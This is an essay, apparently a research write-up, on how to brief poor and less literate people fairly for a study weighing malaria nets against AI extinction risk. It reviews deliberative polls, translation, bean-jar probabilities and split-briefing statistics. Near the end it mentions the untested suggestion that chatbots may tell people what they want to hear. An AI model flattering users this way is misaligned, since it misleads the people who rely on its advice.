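Economists at the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and local universities thought selling the gas abroad was best for Tanzania. Experts also wrote the agenda and answered the questions, so the participants who moved towards this view may have learned why economists favour exports, or they may have picked up what the organisers' experts wanted.

The results suggest that participants did not simply defer to the experts. The International Monetary Fund traditionally advises saving most of the revenue, but deliberation did not increase support for saving. The researchers also surveyed 124 members of the Tanzanian elite from government, universities and charities, who were less keen than ordinary citizens on selling the gas and on international oversight. Deliberation moved citizens further from the elite on both questions. However, the elite group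 was self-selected, and the experts on the panels may have held different views.

Cash payments are the harder case. Both major opposition parties had backed some version of them, the elite opposed them, and poorer people initially liked them most. Deliberation seems to have reduced support more among poorer participants, who had the most to gain from the money, than among richer ones, though this difference might not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

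The quiz gives little support to one innocent explanation, that participants learned how little each person would get. After deliberation about 85% knew where the gas was, compared with 67% of the control group. But only about 20% picked the right range for the yearly revenue per person, which is no better than random guessing among the five ranges offered. In the control group, 16% picked the right range. Participants may still have had good reasons for preferring clinics to cash, but they don't seem to have reached that preference by calculating each person's share.

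The agenda's six topics also left out the question of what share of the money should go to the southern region where the gas was found, although plans to pipe the gas to Dar es Salaam had led to riots in that region in 2013. Comparison with a random control group can't reveal this kind of omission, because every group answered the same questions.

### Facilitators and dominant participants

Researchers had reason to worry about who would lead the discussions, because Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu had found that group leaders largely drove the results of earlier deliberations over oil money in São Tomé and Príncipe. The Tanzanian poll relied on the usual safeguard of passive facilitators.

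The organisers assigned participants and facilitators to groups at random, so they could test whether facilitators or other group members swayed people's views. Participants whose facilitator favoured a policy did not end up favouring it more. Participants also did not drift towards the starting views of their group, or of its men, richer members or more educated members. The least informed participants changed their views roughly as much as the best informed.

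The evidence on fellow participants' influence is weaker than the evidence on facilitators' because the estimates are imprecise. On selling the gas, for example, the estimates are compatible with anything from no influence to a moderate one. The researchers also compared facilitators' opinions with written reports of what each group had said. They describe these tests as finding no relationship, but their table has one statistically significant result, in which the reports leaned *away* from the facilitator's opinion. The researchers had feared the opposite bias, and the main findings don't rely on the reports.

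This is encouraging for the aid study, because it means poor participants with little schooling can take part in a deliberative poll without simply copying the most powerful person in the room. But Tanzanians already knew a good deal about schools, clinics, electricity and government waste. They would have much less knowledge of their own about AI risk to weigh against what an expert told them.

### Three futures for farmers in Andhra Pradesh

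The Indian jury was called Prajateerpu, Telugu for "people's verdict". It met in a village in the state of Andhra Pradesh in June 2001 to consider the future of food and farming. The state government already had a plan, Vision 2020, in which small farmers had almost no say. The World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development (DFID) supported the plan.

Eighteen of the 19 jurors were small farmers, mostly from Dalit castes or indigenous groups, and the other was a woman from a town. Fourteen were women. Many had not finished basic schooling or could not read. In their full report, Pimbert and Wakeford (2002), in *Prajateerpu*, explain that the jurors watched three 30-minute videos, each describing a possible life in 2020:

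1. Under Vision 2020, farms merge and mechanise, farmers adopt genetically modified (GM) crops, and the share of people living off the land falls from 70% to 40%.
2. Farmers grow organic crops for sale, including to foreign supermarkets.
3. Villages rely mainly on local food and local markets, use few bought chemicals, and trade over long distances only in what is left over or can't be produced nearby.

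The videos were styled as news programmes from the future. All three had the same presenters and covered the same five subjects, including the economy, the community and how food reached the market. A British institute, the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), did the research and outlined the scripts, and a Hyderabad company made the films. Pimbert and Wakeford call the films "informed guesses and Utopian sketches", and say they were deliberately dramatic to help jurors imagine each future.

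Thirteen witnesses followed, including critics of globalisation, an organic farming federation, a senior state agriculture official and a representative of the biotechnology company Syngenta. *An introduction to Prajateerpu*, by Pimbert and Wakeford, reports that government, business and civil society had equal time to present their cases. The jurors spent about as long questioning witnesses as listening to them.

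The jurors questioned the witnesses well. When the Syngenta witness linked GM crops to the food needs of a growing population, a farmer called Samaya asked why, in that case, there was surplus food at home that nobody would buy. After two days the jurors noticed that a few of them were doing most of the talking, so they made a rule that the quiet ones would speak first the next day. Pimbert and Wakeford (2003), in *Prajateerpu, power and knowledge*, also report that jurors sometimes felt undermined by what a witness had said or implied.

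The jurors could choose one video, combine parts of all three or devise something else. In their verdict, they opposed GM crops, contract farming, the merging of farms and the planned fall in farming livelihoods. They wanted self-reliance and community control over resources, which is close to the third video.

### Who was missing from the oversight panel

A retired Supreme Court judge chaired the five-member oversight panel. Two members reviewed the video scripts, and all five could comment on fairness at the end of each day. The panel was satisfied with the process.

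The panel was less independent than this suggests. One member worked for the Dutch aid agency, which paid 65% of the costs. Another came from Girijan Deepika, an indigenous people's organisation. Groups linked to both bodies had suggested possible jurors. The panel members may still have judged fairly, but it would have been awkward for people who had helped to fund or recruit the jury to declare it biased.

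The organisers had also wanted the plan's foreign supporters to be involved, but neither DFID nor the World Bank took part. Accounts differ slightly. Pimbert and Wakeford's introduction describes DFID as "unable to send an official delegate". *The people's vision*, a later article by Kuruganti, Pimbert and Wakeford, says that DFID agreed to join the panel but withdrew before the hearings, and that the World Bank declined. Either way, the two bodies lost the chance to object to the scripts before the jurors saw them. The plan was still defended, since state officials gave evidence for it and one of the three facilitators worked on a state government programme.

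### The charge of bias and the reply

In March 2002 one of the jurors, Anjamma, presented the verdict at the UK Parliament. DFID's India office complained to the two British institutes behind the project that the report contained "gross misinformation". One of them, the Institute of Development Studies, which received 60 to 70% of its funding from DFID, took the report off its shelves and later added a disclaimer. The other, IIED, kept the report online. DFID India said in its published reply, *Reflections on the e-forum and Prajateerpu report* (2003), that it did not wholly endorse highly industrialised farming.

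The institutes then opened an online forum about the method. Scoones and Thompson, who moderated it, summarise the complaints in *Participatory processes for policy change* (2003). The directors of the two institutes argued that the choice of scenarios was a "self-fulfilling prophesy", because jurors like these could only have chosen one of them. Others objected that the jurors were not a random sample, or that the report read like lobbying.

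The complaint about the jurors is the easiest to answer. The organisers said openly that they wanted poor and marginal farmers, and even the two directors accepted this as legitimate if the report made it clear. A jury chosen this way can show what such farmers want after hearing the evidence, but not what people across Andhra Pradesh want. A smaller problem is that, although the recruiters looked for farmers without close ties to campaigning organisations, every juror had some involvement with a local group, and some may have brought the group's opinions with them.

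I find the complaint about the videos harder to assess. Small farmers would probably have rejected a plan to move many of them off the land even if the film about it was accurate, so their verdict is poor evidence that the film was slanted. Deshingkar and Johnson, two researchers who had studied how poor people in the state made a living, made a better criticism. They thought that three scenarios were too few, and that poor people did not oppose new technology as such but wanted to know about debts, hidden costs and the effect on jobs. No video represented the view of a farmer who would accept GM cotton on the right terms.

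The organisers' main defence was that small farmers had been shut out of the debate on Vision 2020 (Wakeford and Pimbert 2004, *Prajateerpu, power and knowledge*). The project therefore gave farmers' perspectives "more prominence than those of the professionals" who had already shaped policy. The organisers also rejected "naïve notions of 'objective truth'" as a standard. When journalists asked whether anyone had coached the jurors, one juror replied, "We will not let anyone tell us what we should say."

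Kuruganti and colleagues add that the jurors wrote their own vision instead of choosing a ready-made one, and that critics had not attended the hearings or watched the full video record. Some critics later wrote that several witnesses had called the process rigged. According to Kuruganti and colleagues, only one had complained, a very rich farmer who thought there were too many poor people on the jury. Kavitha Kuruganti was one of the facilitators, so this account is not neutral, and neither are the accounts of critics who depended on DFID for money.

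The argument about excluded views justifies assembling a jury of poor farmers and taking its verdict to London, but it doesn't justify tilting the videos. The organisers don't use it that way, since they maintain that the videos were fair. A briefer in the aid study could easily make this mistake, feeling that poor people's concerns have been ignored for so long that malaria deserves the better film. But the foundation has already responded to that exclusion by asking poor people how to spend the money. If it also tilts the briefing towards what it assumes they care about, it will learn less about what they think.

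Nobody showed a second set of videos to a second jury, so the dispute over their influence can't be settled now.

### Whom an online forum leaves out

In 2024, Meta and Stanford held a forum entirely online in which people from India, Nigeria, South Africa and other countries deliberated about how AI agents should behave.

A video discussion is far cheaper than bringing 370 people to Dar es Salaam, and nobody has to leave a farm or a child for two days. But joining one requires a suitable device, a steady connection and some confidence online, and many of the poorest people in all three countries have none of these. Nigeria has hundreds of languages and India's constitution lists 22, so a forum that works only in English, or in English and one other major language, will also miss many people. They will tend to be poorer, more rural and less schooled than those it reaches.

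Weighting the results by age, sex and region doesn't fix this, because a rural woman who spends her evenings online may think about AI quite differently from a neighbour who has never used the internet. The gap may be tolerable for a company that wants to know what its likely customers think of AI agents, but the foundation in the aid study also wants to hear from people who have never used the internet.

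The Tanzanian project kept poor and less literate people involved by visiting them at home, paying for their travel and giving them phones. Even so, richer and better-informed respondents were somewhat easier to reach for the last interview.

### Speech, pictures and private answers

The aid study's briefing would have to work for people who can't read. The obvious format is a short film followed by a discussion in which people can ask to see parts again. The Tanzanian result suggests that the film alone might change little, so if the foundation can't afford a national gathering, it should at least pay for discussions in each village.

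Prajateerpu's producers had a sensible rule of using the same presenters and the same list of subjects in every film. The malaria and AI films should also have the same length and style. Pictures create a problem that a written sheet avoids, because a camera crew can film a real child with malaria but has to invent any picture of an AI catastrophe. Real footage may make malaria feel more urgent, and a staged disaster could make AI risk look either terrifying or silly. It would be safer for both films to show a person talking, with simple drawings.

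The questions need as much care as the film. In Tanzania, interviewers read them aloud, described two groups of people with opposite views, and asked where the respondent stood between them. Several questions described the trade-off in each choice. This mattered because when interviewers simply asked how important health and education were, nearly everyone in every group gave the highest answer, both before and after. Views changed only on questions where people had to choose between services and infrastructure. Asking people to divide a fixed $100 also forces them to choose.

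A drawback of reading aloud is that participants who can't fill in a questionnaire have to tell an interviewer their answers, and may give the ones that seem polite. In the aid study, the interviewer could give each participant 20 tokens and two covered boxes, one marked with a picture of a bed net and the other with a picture of a computer. The participant would divide the tokens between the boxes while the interviewer looked away. Researchers should check in a trial run that everyone knows what the pictures stand for.

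### Translating "extinction risk"

In Andhra Pradesh, the facilitators had to explain both terms translated from English and Telugu dialect words that some jurors didn't know. Farming terms at least refer to things farmers have seen, but "extinction risk from AI" contains three ideas that may be new to participants, and a translator can unintentionally slant each of them.

In Swahili, for example, one term for artificial intelligence is *akili bandia*, and *bandia* also means "fake", which might make the subject sound like a trick. *Hatari* can mean either "risk" or "danger", so a sentence about a small risk may sound like a warning. The usual verb for extinction, *kutoweka*, also means "to disappear", so a listener might imagine people going missing.

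The standard check is for one person to translate the text and another to translate it back without seeing the original. This catches mistakes, but both translators will be educated and know what the phrase is supposed to mean. The foundation should also play the recording to perhaps 20 people with little schooling and ask them to retell it. If several retell it as a story about a factory accident or the end times in scripture, the wording needs to change. "Everyone in the world would die, and no children would be born after that" is longer than "extinction", but it is much harder to misunderstand.

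The same people should hear both halves of the briefing. Everyone in a malarial country has a word for malaria, so the AI half will need more explanation. Some of the extra time this takes is unavoidable, and the foundation should report it.

### Local speakers for both causes

A nurse who has treated malaria for twenty years could talk to participants in their own language and answer almost any question from experience. The AI expert might be a foreigner who speaks through an interpreter, which halves the time for content and makes jokes and quick replies nearly impossible. Participants might trust the nurse more for reasons unrelated to the evidence, or they might defer to the foreigner as the more important guest.

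Few low-income countries have many specialists in catastrophic AI risk, but most have computer scientists. The foundation could pay two computer scientists to study the risk-concerned and skeptical accounts for a few weeks, then present them in the local language. Specialists from each side could test the presenters with hard questions beforehand and stay available by phone for questions they can't answer. The presenters would have less expertise than the specialists, but the contest with the nurse would be fairer.

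### Showing one chance in a thousand

The weak quiz results on the size of Tanzania's gas revenue are a warning about numbers, and probabilities are at least as abstract.

Objects can help. In rural Malawi, Adeline Delavande and Hans-Peter Kohler asked people to put up to ten beans on a plate to show how likely something was. Nearly everyone gave an event at least as many beans over a longer period as over a shorter one, so most understood the basic idea. Ten beans can't show anything smaller than one in ten, however, and the 2023 skeptics' estimate was about one in 1,000. The aid study would need more beans:

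> Here are two jars with 1,000 beans in each. Each bean is one way that the years until 2100 could go. A black bean means AI kills everyone or ruins life for everyone forever. A white bean means this does not happen. One group that studied the question would put 200 black beans in its jar. Another group would put one black bean in its jar. Nobody knows the right number.

The jars should be the same size, because one black bean out of ten and one out of 1,000 can look alike to people who notice only the black bean. Presenters should alternate which jar they show first. They should probably not let participants draw beans, since a few dozen draws from the skeptics' jar would almost certainly all be white, and participants might conclude that the disaster is impossible.

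As with "10 out of 100", some participants may think each bean is a person. Malaria figures do count people, so the malaria half should use something else, such as drawings of the 20 nets that $100 buys. Before anyone divides the tokens, the interviewer could point to a black bean and ask who dies if it comes up.

Some people will answer wrongly even after a second explanation. Hou and colleagues required their American readers to pass a comprehension test, which is reasonable when almost everyone can pass. Here, such a test could exclude many of the poorest and least schooled participants, leaving a sample that no longer resembled the country. The foundation should keep the answers of people who fail and report the average twice, once for everyone and once for those who understood the beans. If the two averages were far apart, the first would partly reflect confusion about the beans, and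 the second would come from a more educated group than the foundation set out to ask.

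## Testing a briefing for slant

Even if the aid study's participants understand the beans, the films and the tokens, their briefing could still be slanted. The size of the change in their answers won't show whether it is, because even a fair briefing ought to change the views of people who had barely heard of AI risk. A large shift could come from learning, slant or both. Knowing how far briefings tend to move people's views is still useful, because a slant does more damage when the shift is large.

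### An hour at Harvard

The most direct measurement on AI extinction comes from a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book the event was about. The talk, conversation and questions took about an hour. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%.

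The 20-point jump in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. Respondents picked one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the analysis treats each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median jumped when the middle answer moved into the next range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Twenty-nine people moved up and six moved down.

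| Familiarity with the subject before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The top row is the closest match to the aid study's participants, but 60% of 15 is only nine people. The audience also rated its earlier familiarity after the event, when an hour with a specialist may have made some people feel they had known very little. Still, it is plausible that newcomers change their views most, whichever way an event leans. Opinion of AI improved in Meta's 2023 forum, and the shift was especially notable among people who had been unfamiliar with AI, according to *Science and Technology*, a page from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab behind the forum.

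People who choose to attend such a talk may be unusually open to the speaker's argument, or may already agree with most of it, so their views could shift more or less than other people's would. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who disliked the talk were less likely to fill in the second survey, the average rise is too high.

The study had no control group, and this isn't in its long list of limitations. Even so, something about the event almost certainly caused the rise, because outside news could hardly have changed the audience's views within an hour. But a control group that heard an unrelated talk would have shown how much people's answers change when they answer the same question twice. A second audience that heard a skeptic would have been even more useful. If newcomers' answers had fallen by 12 points after that talk, the Harvard result would mostly be evidence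 that newcomers agree with whoever is speaking.

Soares wrote the study with Greg Kestin, who moderated the conversation, so both were evaluating their own event. They disclose this, and the polling was anonymous, so there is little reason to doubt the counts. Kestin and Soares note that people who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, and they take this as a sign that those people had updated their beliefs. That interpretation deserves more caution than the counts, because a persuasive but one-sided talk would also make people more confident.

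### A stronger comparison from Norway

A deliberative poll in Norway had a much better comparison group (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024, *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*). Participants were asked whether the government should use AI to help decide where refugees settle, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to parole. At two online events in June and September 2022, 118 people discussed AI and a comparison group of 89 discussed capturing and storing carbon dioxide. Both groups received briefing material in advance and then spent five hours in moderated discussions and sessions with experts (Arnesen, *Enhancing public sector AI*).

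The carbon group therefore had the same kind of experience without the content about AI. Its support for the three uses of AI barely changed. Support in the AI group rose by 0.85 to 1 point more than in the carbon group, on a scale from 1 to 7. Arnesen and colleagues report that the AI group's average on parole rose from 3.6, slightly opposed, to 4.5, slightly in favour.

This comparison rules out the news and the general effects of taking part as explanations, but it can't rule out slant. If the material had played down the danger of an unfair parole algorithm, the researchers would have seen the same pattern. They conclude that people became more supportive after learning more. Participants did report knowing more about AI, but people who have read a slanted briefing also feel they know more.

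### Reading, listening and discussing

The Norwegian poll combined reading, discussion and expert answers. To check a briefing for slant, the foundation needs to know which of these changes people's views, because testing only the information sheet would miss a bias in the expert session.

Goodin and Niemeyer, in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, analysed an Australian citizens' jury on the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through rainforest in Queensland. They found that the jurors' attitudes changed more while they were receiving information than during the formal discussion. Niemeyer and Blamey (2005), in *Deliberation in the Wilderness*, describe how the 12 jurors spent four days visiting the road, questioning technical and community witnesses and writing a report. Their views converged as they came to discount the slogans that had dominated public debate. Information can therefore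 reduce people's existing slant. But 12 people is a tiny sample, and the discussion came second, when the jurors' attitudes may already have changed most of the way.

An experiment in Connecticut seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues studied 133 people at a weekend deliberative poll in 2002 on whether to expand a local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. Everyone received a briefing on both issues beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned half of the small groups to discuss the airport first and half to discuss revenue sharing first, then surveyed everyone before the groups switched topics.

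People who had just discussed revenue sharing had moved 0.31 points, on a scale from −1 to 1, away from local control and towards voluntary or state-encouraged sharing. Those who had so far discussed only the airport had received the same briefing but had barely moved (−0.01). Their score on factual questions about revenue sharing had risen by 6 percentage points, compared with 40 among those who had discussed it. On the airport, the difference between the two halves of the sample was small and not statistically significant. The local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year but had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times, so Farrar and colleagues suggest that formal deliberation has more effect on issues people know less about.

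Hearing and questioning experts could have caused much of the change in both Queensland and Connecticut, which would reconcile these results. The "information" phase in Queensland included live witnesses, and the "deliberation" in Connecticut included questions to panels of experts. This explanation would also fit Tanzania, where a video alone had no significant effect on policy views. Other participants probably matter too. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, recorded who said what to whom at a nationally representative event and found that well-justified arguments between peers consistently predicted changes of opinion.

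In the aid study, AI risk resembles revenue sharing and malaria resembles the airport, so the foundation should expect the expert session to influence the AI half of the choice more than the malaria half. It should therefore test the whole briefing, including the speakers, not just the sheet.

### Asking participants whether it was fair

The easiest test is to ask the people who received the briefing whether it was biased. The Jefferson Center has done this since 1981. Its *Summary of Bias Ratings of Citizens Jury Projects* lists full results for 37 projects, and in 29 of them nobody was dissatisfied. The highest share dissatisfied was 12.5%, for a 1995 jury on traffic congestion.

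That is a good record, but the question was about the staff's behaviour, so a juror who thought the witnesses were lopsided could still answer "very satisfied". With slight variations in wording, the center told jurors that it wanted its staff and volunteers to run the project without bias, then asked how satisfied they were on that point. Starting with the organiser's good intentions also makes a complaint feel rude after several days together.

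A better question would still miss a lot, because people can't notice the absence of an argument they have never heard. For example, the opening for the aid study mentioned that many governments and charities "already pay" to fight malaria. A reader who doesn't know that extra money for bed nets still saves lives has no reason to object. Persuasion makes the problem worse. People convinced by a slanted briefing will compare it with their new opinion and find that it matches, so the most persuasive slanted briefings may get the best ratings.

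Some experimental evidence suggests that people's ratings of a source are a poor guide to its influence on them. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six AI models. Participants thought DeepSeek's model was accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the other models on most of these qualities. Yet there was no significant overall difference in how the models changed people's opinions. If the same is true of briefings, the foundation can learn little from good ratings about how much its text has changed people's opinions.

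Participants are better at noticing problems in what they can see. In South Australia's 2016 jury on nuclear waste, some jurors questioned how the organisers had chosen the witnesses. The head of the firm running the jury replied that it had added only three witnesses, on subjects the jurors had asked about, such as radiation and health (InDaily, *Nuclear jurors question witness selection process*, 2016).

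The foundation could learn more by asking participants a blunter question: "Which cause do you think the people who made this film wanted you to choose?" If 70% say AI risk and 10% say malaria, something in the film probably gave that impression, whether or not participants considered it unfair. The foundation could also ask participants for the best reason to make the choice they didn't make. If people who favour malaria can explain the case for AI risk, but people who favour AI risk can't give any reason to choose malaria, the film needs to explain the case for malaria better.

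### Asking the opposing experts

Experts can notice missing arguments that participants can't. The worried and skeptical forecasters of 2023 could list each other's best arguments fairly accurately, so reviewers like them would probably notice if a briefing left one out.

To turn a review into a test, the committee should hide who wrote the draft and ask every reviewer the same three questions. Which side does the draft favour, on a scale from −3 to 3? What is missing? Which way would it move someone who had never heard of the subject? Reviewers should send their answers to the committee separately, before they talk to one another.

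The committee learns very little if worried reviewers say the text favours skeptics and skeptical reviewers say it favours the worried, because both a fair text and one that treats both sides badly could draw those complaints. A reviewer's complaint that the text is too kind to their own side is much more informative, because that reviewer has no obvious motive to make it.

Experts reviewing a briefing can miss faults because they know the subject so well. Someone who has spent ten years on AI risk fills in missing steps without noticing, but a farmer hearing the film will not. Experts may also argue at length about the word "might" and overlook a drawing that makes half the audience laugh. They can find many of a briefing's faults, but they can only guess how much each one matters to its audience.

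### Looking for a lean across many events

Researchers can also look for slant across many briefings, as Gastil and colleagues did with 65 statements from deliberative polls. Trained coders who didn't know the hypotheses rated each statement on qualities such as how liberal or cosmopolitan it was. The researchers then compared these ratings with the change in support for each statement, so a rise from 36% to 51% scored +15.

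The correlation between how far opinion moved and liberalism was 0.02, which is practically zero. The correlation with cosmopolitan values was 0.21, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. The sample was small, so a slight lean to the left or right could still have gone undetected.

This method is more useful to an organisation that runs many events than to a foundation with one study. It also can't separate slant from learning. The Norwegian poll and Meta's 2023 forum both left people more favourable to AI, and *Deliberation and AI Optimism* (Arnesen, Tai and Serban) cites earlier research showing that deliberative polls can have this effect. The evidence may favour optimism about refugee placement and chatbots. But James Fishkin and Alice Siu of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab worked on both polls, so the way the lab prepares briefings could also explain the shift. That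 explanation would become less likely if other organisations got the same result with their own materials and experts.

Opposite biases can also cancel out. Five polls slanted towards alarm and five slanted towards reassurance would show no overall lean.

### A split-briefing test for the aid study

Suppose the foundation runs a split-briefing test with the two separate committees suggested earlier, and reviewers from both sides agree that each committee's briefing is defensible. Briefing A opens with the scientists' warnings and includes two AI researchers among its speakers. Briefing B opens with what bed nets achieve and includes only one AI researcher. The foundation randomly assigns 400 people to each briefing.

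These results are invented. After Briefing A, 152 of the 400 people (38%) give at least half of their $100 to AI risk. After Briefing B, 96 people (24%) do, a gap of 14 percentage points.

Some of that gap could be luck, because the draw might have put more worried people in one group. The standard error measures how much such a gap would vary from draw to draw:

√(0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 400 + 0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.032

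Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 6 points, so the true gap is probably between 8 and 20 points. The foundation can therefore be fairly sure that the choice of briefing changed people's answers.

The test doesn't show which briefing is slanted. Briefing A might exaggerate the danger, Briefing B might play it down, or both might be reasonable, because the subject can be reasonably summarized in more than one way. Adding a third group with no briefing would show which version changed people's views more, but uninformed views aren't a neutral standard either.

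Suppose the foundation had decided beforehand to count the briefings as invariant if the gap was under 10 points. To pass, the whole likely range would have to be below 10. A range of 8 to 20 would not pass, but the foundation couldn't be sure the briefings had failed, because the true gap might still be under 10. With the same margin of error, the briefings could pass only if the observed gap was no more than about 4 points. With only 100 people per briefing, the margin of error would be about 13 points, so even two briefings with identical results couldn't pass. A small study that finds "no significant difference" between its briefings has therefore not shown that they are interchangeable.

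People in the same village who get different briefings will probably compare them. The foundation could avoid this by giving everyone in a village the same version, but neighbours tend to think alike, so 20 neighbours provide less information than 20 strangers. With 40 villages of 20 participants and a mild correlation (0.05) between neighbours, the margin of error grows from 6 points to about 9. The 14-point gap would still be distinguishable from zero, though less clearly.

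Farrar and colleagues raise a more basic objection to giving people different material. Only some of them would receive the best version, leaving a smaller sample for estimating what an informed public thinks. In Connecticut the researchers avoided this by varying only the order in which people discussed two issues, so everyone discussed both. The objection is strong when organisers know which version is best, but on AI risk they don't. Giving 800 people a single disputed briefing would give a precise estimate of what people think after reading it, but it would be doubtful whether an informed public would think the same.

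The Connecticut design also suggests a compromise in which participants could divide their tokens after one briefing, then receive the other and divide them again, so that everyone hears both versions. If the groups ended up close together, the initial gap probably came from arguments that each group had not yet heard. If they stayed far apart, first impressions were hard to change. Comparing the first divisions is still cleaner, since some people will stick to their earlier answer just to be consistent.

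To find out which choice matters, the foundation could independently vary whether participants see probabilities and whether they hear about AI first. It would randomly assign 200 people to each of the four versions, and each comparison would still use all 800. This would settle the committee's argument about printing numbers without a separate study.

### Reporting a range

If the foundation had given all 800 people Briefing A, it would have reported that 38% gave at least half to AI risk, with a margin of error of about 3 points. If it had given them all Briefing B, it would have reported 24%, with about the same margin. Both reports would have looked precise, but their ranges wouldn't overlap. The usual margin of error covers chance in who was sampled but not the choice of briefing, which matters more in this example.

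Averaging the two results to 31% would hide the problem. The foundation should publish both:

The share of participants who gave at least half of the money to reducing AI risk was 24% after one briefing and 38% after the other, although reviewers from both sides had accepted both briefings. Allowing for chance as well as the choice of briefing, the share could be anywhere from about 20% to 43%. After either briefing, most participants gave more than half of the money to malaria prevention.

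The last sentence reports the study's firmest finding, because most people gave more than half to malaria after either briefing (62% after Briefing A and 76% after Briefing B). The claim a newspaper might prefer, "a third want AI risk to get half the money", is less firm because it depends on an average of two conflicting figures.

Whether the range matters to the foundation depends on its funding threshold. If it had planned to fund work on AI risk as long as at least 10% of people gave that cause half or more, the results from both briefings support funding, so the slant doesn't affect the decision. If the threshold was 30%, only the results from Briefing A support funding, and the foundation should admit that the study hasn't answered its question.

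A range can also mislead, because it covers only the two briefings the foundation tested. A third defensible version might give 45% or 15%. Organisers could make their results look solid by testing two nearly identical texts, or make public opinion look unstable by testing two extreme ones. To prevent this, they should publish both briefings in full, along with the reviewers' comments, before anyone sees the results.

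### Language models as drafters and auditors

Preparing several briefings is expensive, but a language model could draft ten versions in an afternoon. It could also search a draft for loaded words and missing arguments. Whether the foundation should rely on a model for either task depends partly on how language models influence people.

The experiment by Hewitt and colleagues is the closest evidence, although it tested conversations rather than written briefings. It used 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The 4,088 participants each chatted with one of six AI models from 2025. Three-quarters of them discussed a policy topic, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed a policy topic said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, their opinions tended to move in the same direction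 as opinion had in the polls. The travel group showed no such pattern.

It is mildly reassuring that a ten-minute chat seems to shift people's views in roughly the same way as a day or more of reading, discussion and expert answers. But Hewitt and colleagues use deliberative polls as their standard of good influence, so if a poll's briefing was slanted, a model with the same slant would score well. They acknowledge that such a poll can't be completely free of bias. Also, 34 of the proposals are about how chatbots should behave, and a chatbot is a questionable choice of neutral adviser on that subject.

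Unlike deliberation in the polls, the conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The researchers suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear, but they didn't test this. In the aid study, a chatbot that answered participants' questions would also give each of them a slightly different briefing, which no committee could approve in advance. Using a model to draft a fixed text is much safer, because people can read it before anyone uses it.

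The similarity between the six models suggests that one may be a poor check on another. If models from different companies push people in much the same direction, a second model may share the first one's blind spots and therefore approve its draft. On AI risk, the companies that make the models also have a conflict of interest, because they have a stake in what the public thinks of AI.

The foundation can at least test a model before relying on it as an auditor. It could take a reasonable text, plant known faults in some copies (a loaded word, a missing reply, a probability without a date), and count how many the model finds and how often it reports a fault in a clean copy. It could also swap the two sides, so that every sentence about AI risk became a similar sentence about malaria. If the model calls one version balanced and the other slanted, it is biased. A model that passes these checks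 would be useful for a first review, but people from both sides should still make the final decision.

Public distrust of AI is a separate obstacle. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) described deliberation tasks to 1,850 Germans and told each at random that either AI or people would do them. Respondents told that AI would do the tasks were less willing to take part and expected a lower-quality discussion, though both effects were small (about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations). The tasks that put people off included summarising content and structuring arguments, which are also part of drafting a briefing. Respondents judged only a description, and people who use such a system may like it better.

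The effect was larger among people who thought AI was risky and small or absent among those who saw it as beneficial. This matters more for a study of AI risk than for most topics, because it could bias the sample. If the invitation said that AI wrote the briefing, some of the most worried people might not take part, and the remaining participants would give less to AI risk even if the text was fair. Hiding the use of AI would avoid this but deceive everyone. The foundation could instead have people write and sign the briefing, use AI only to check it, and say so in the invitation. The German respondents rated fact-checking by AI about the same as fact-checking by people.
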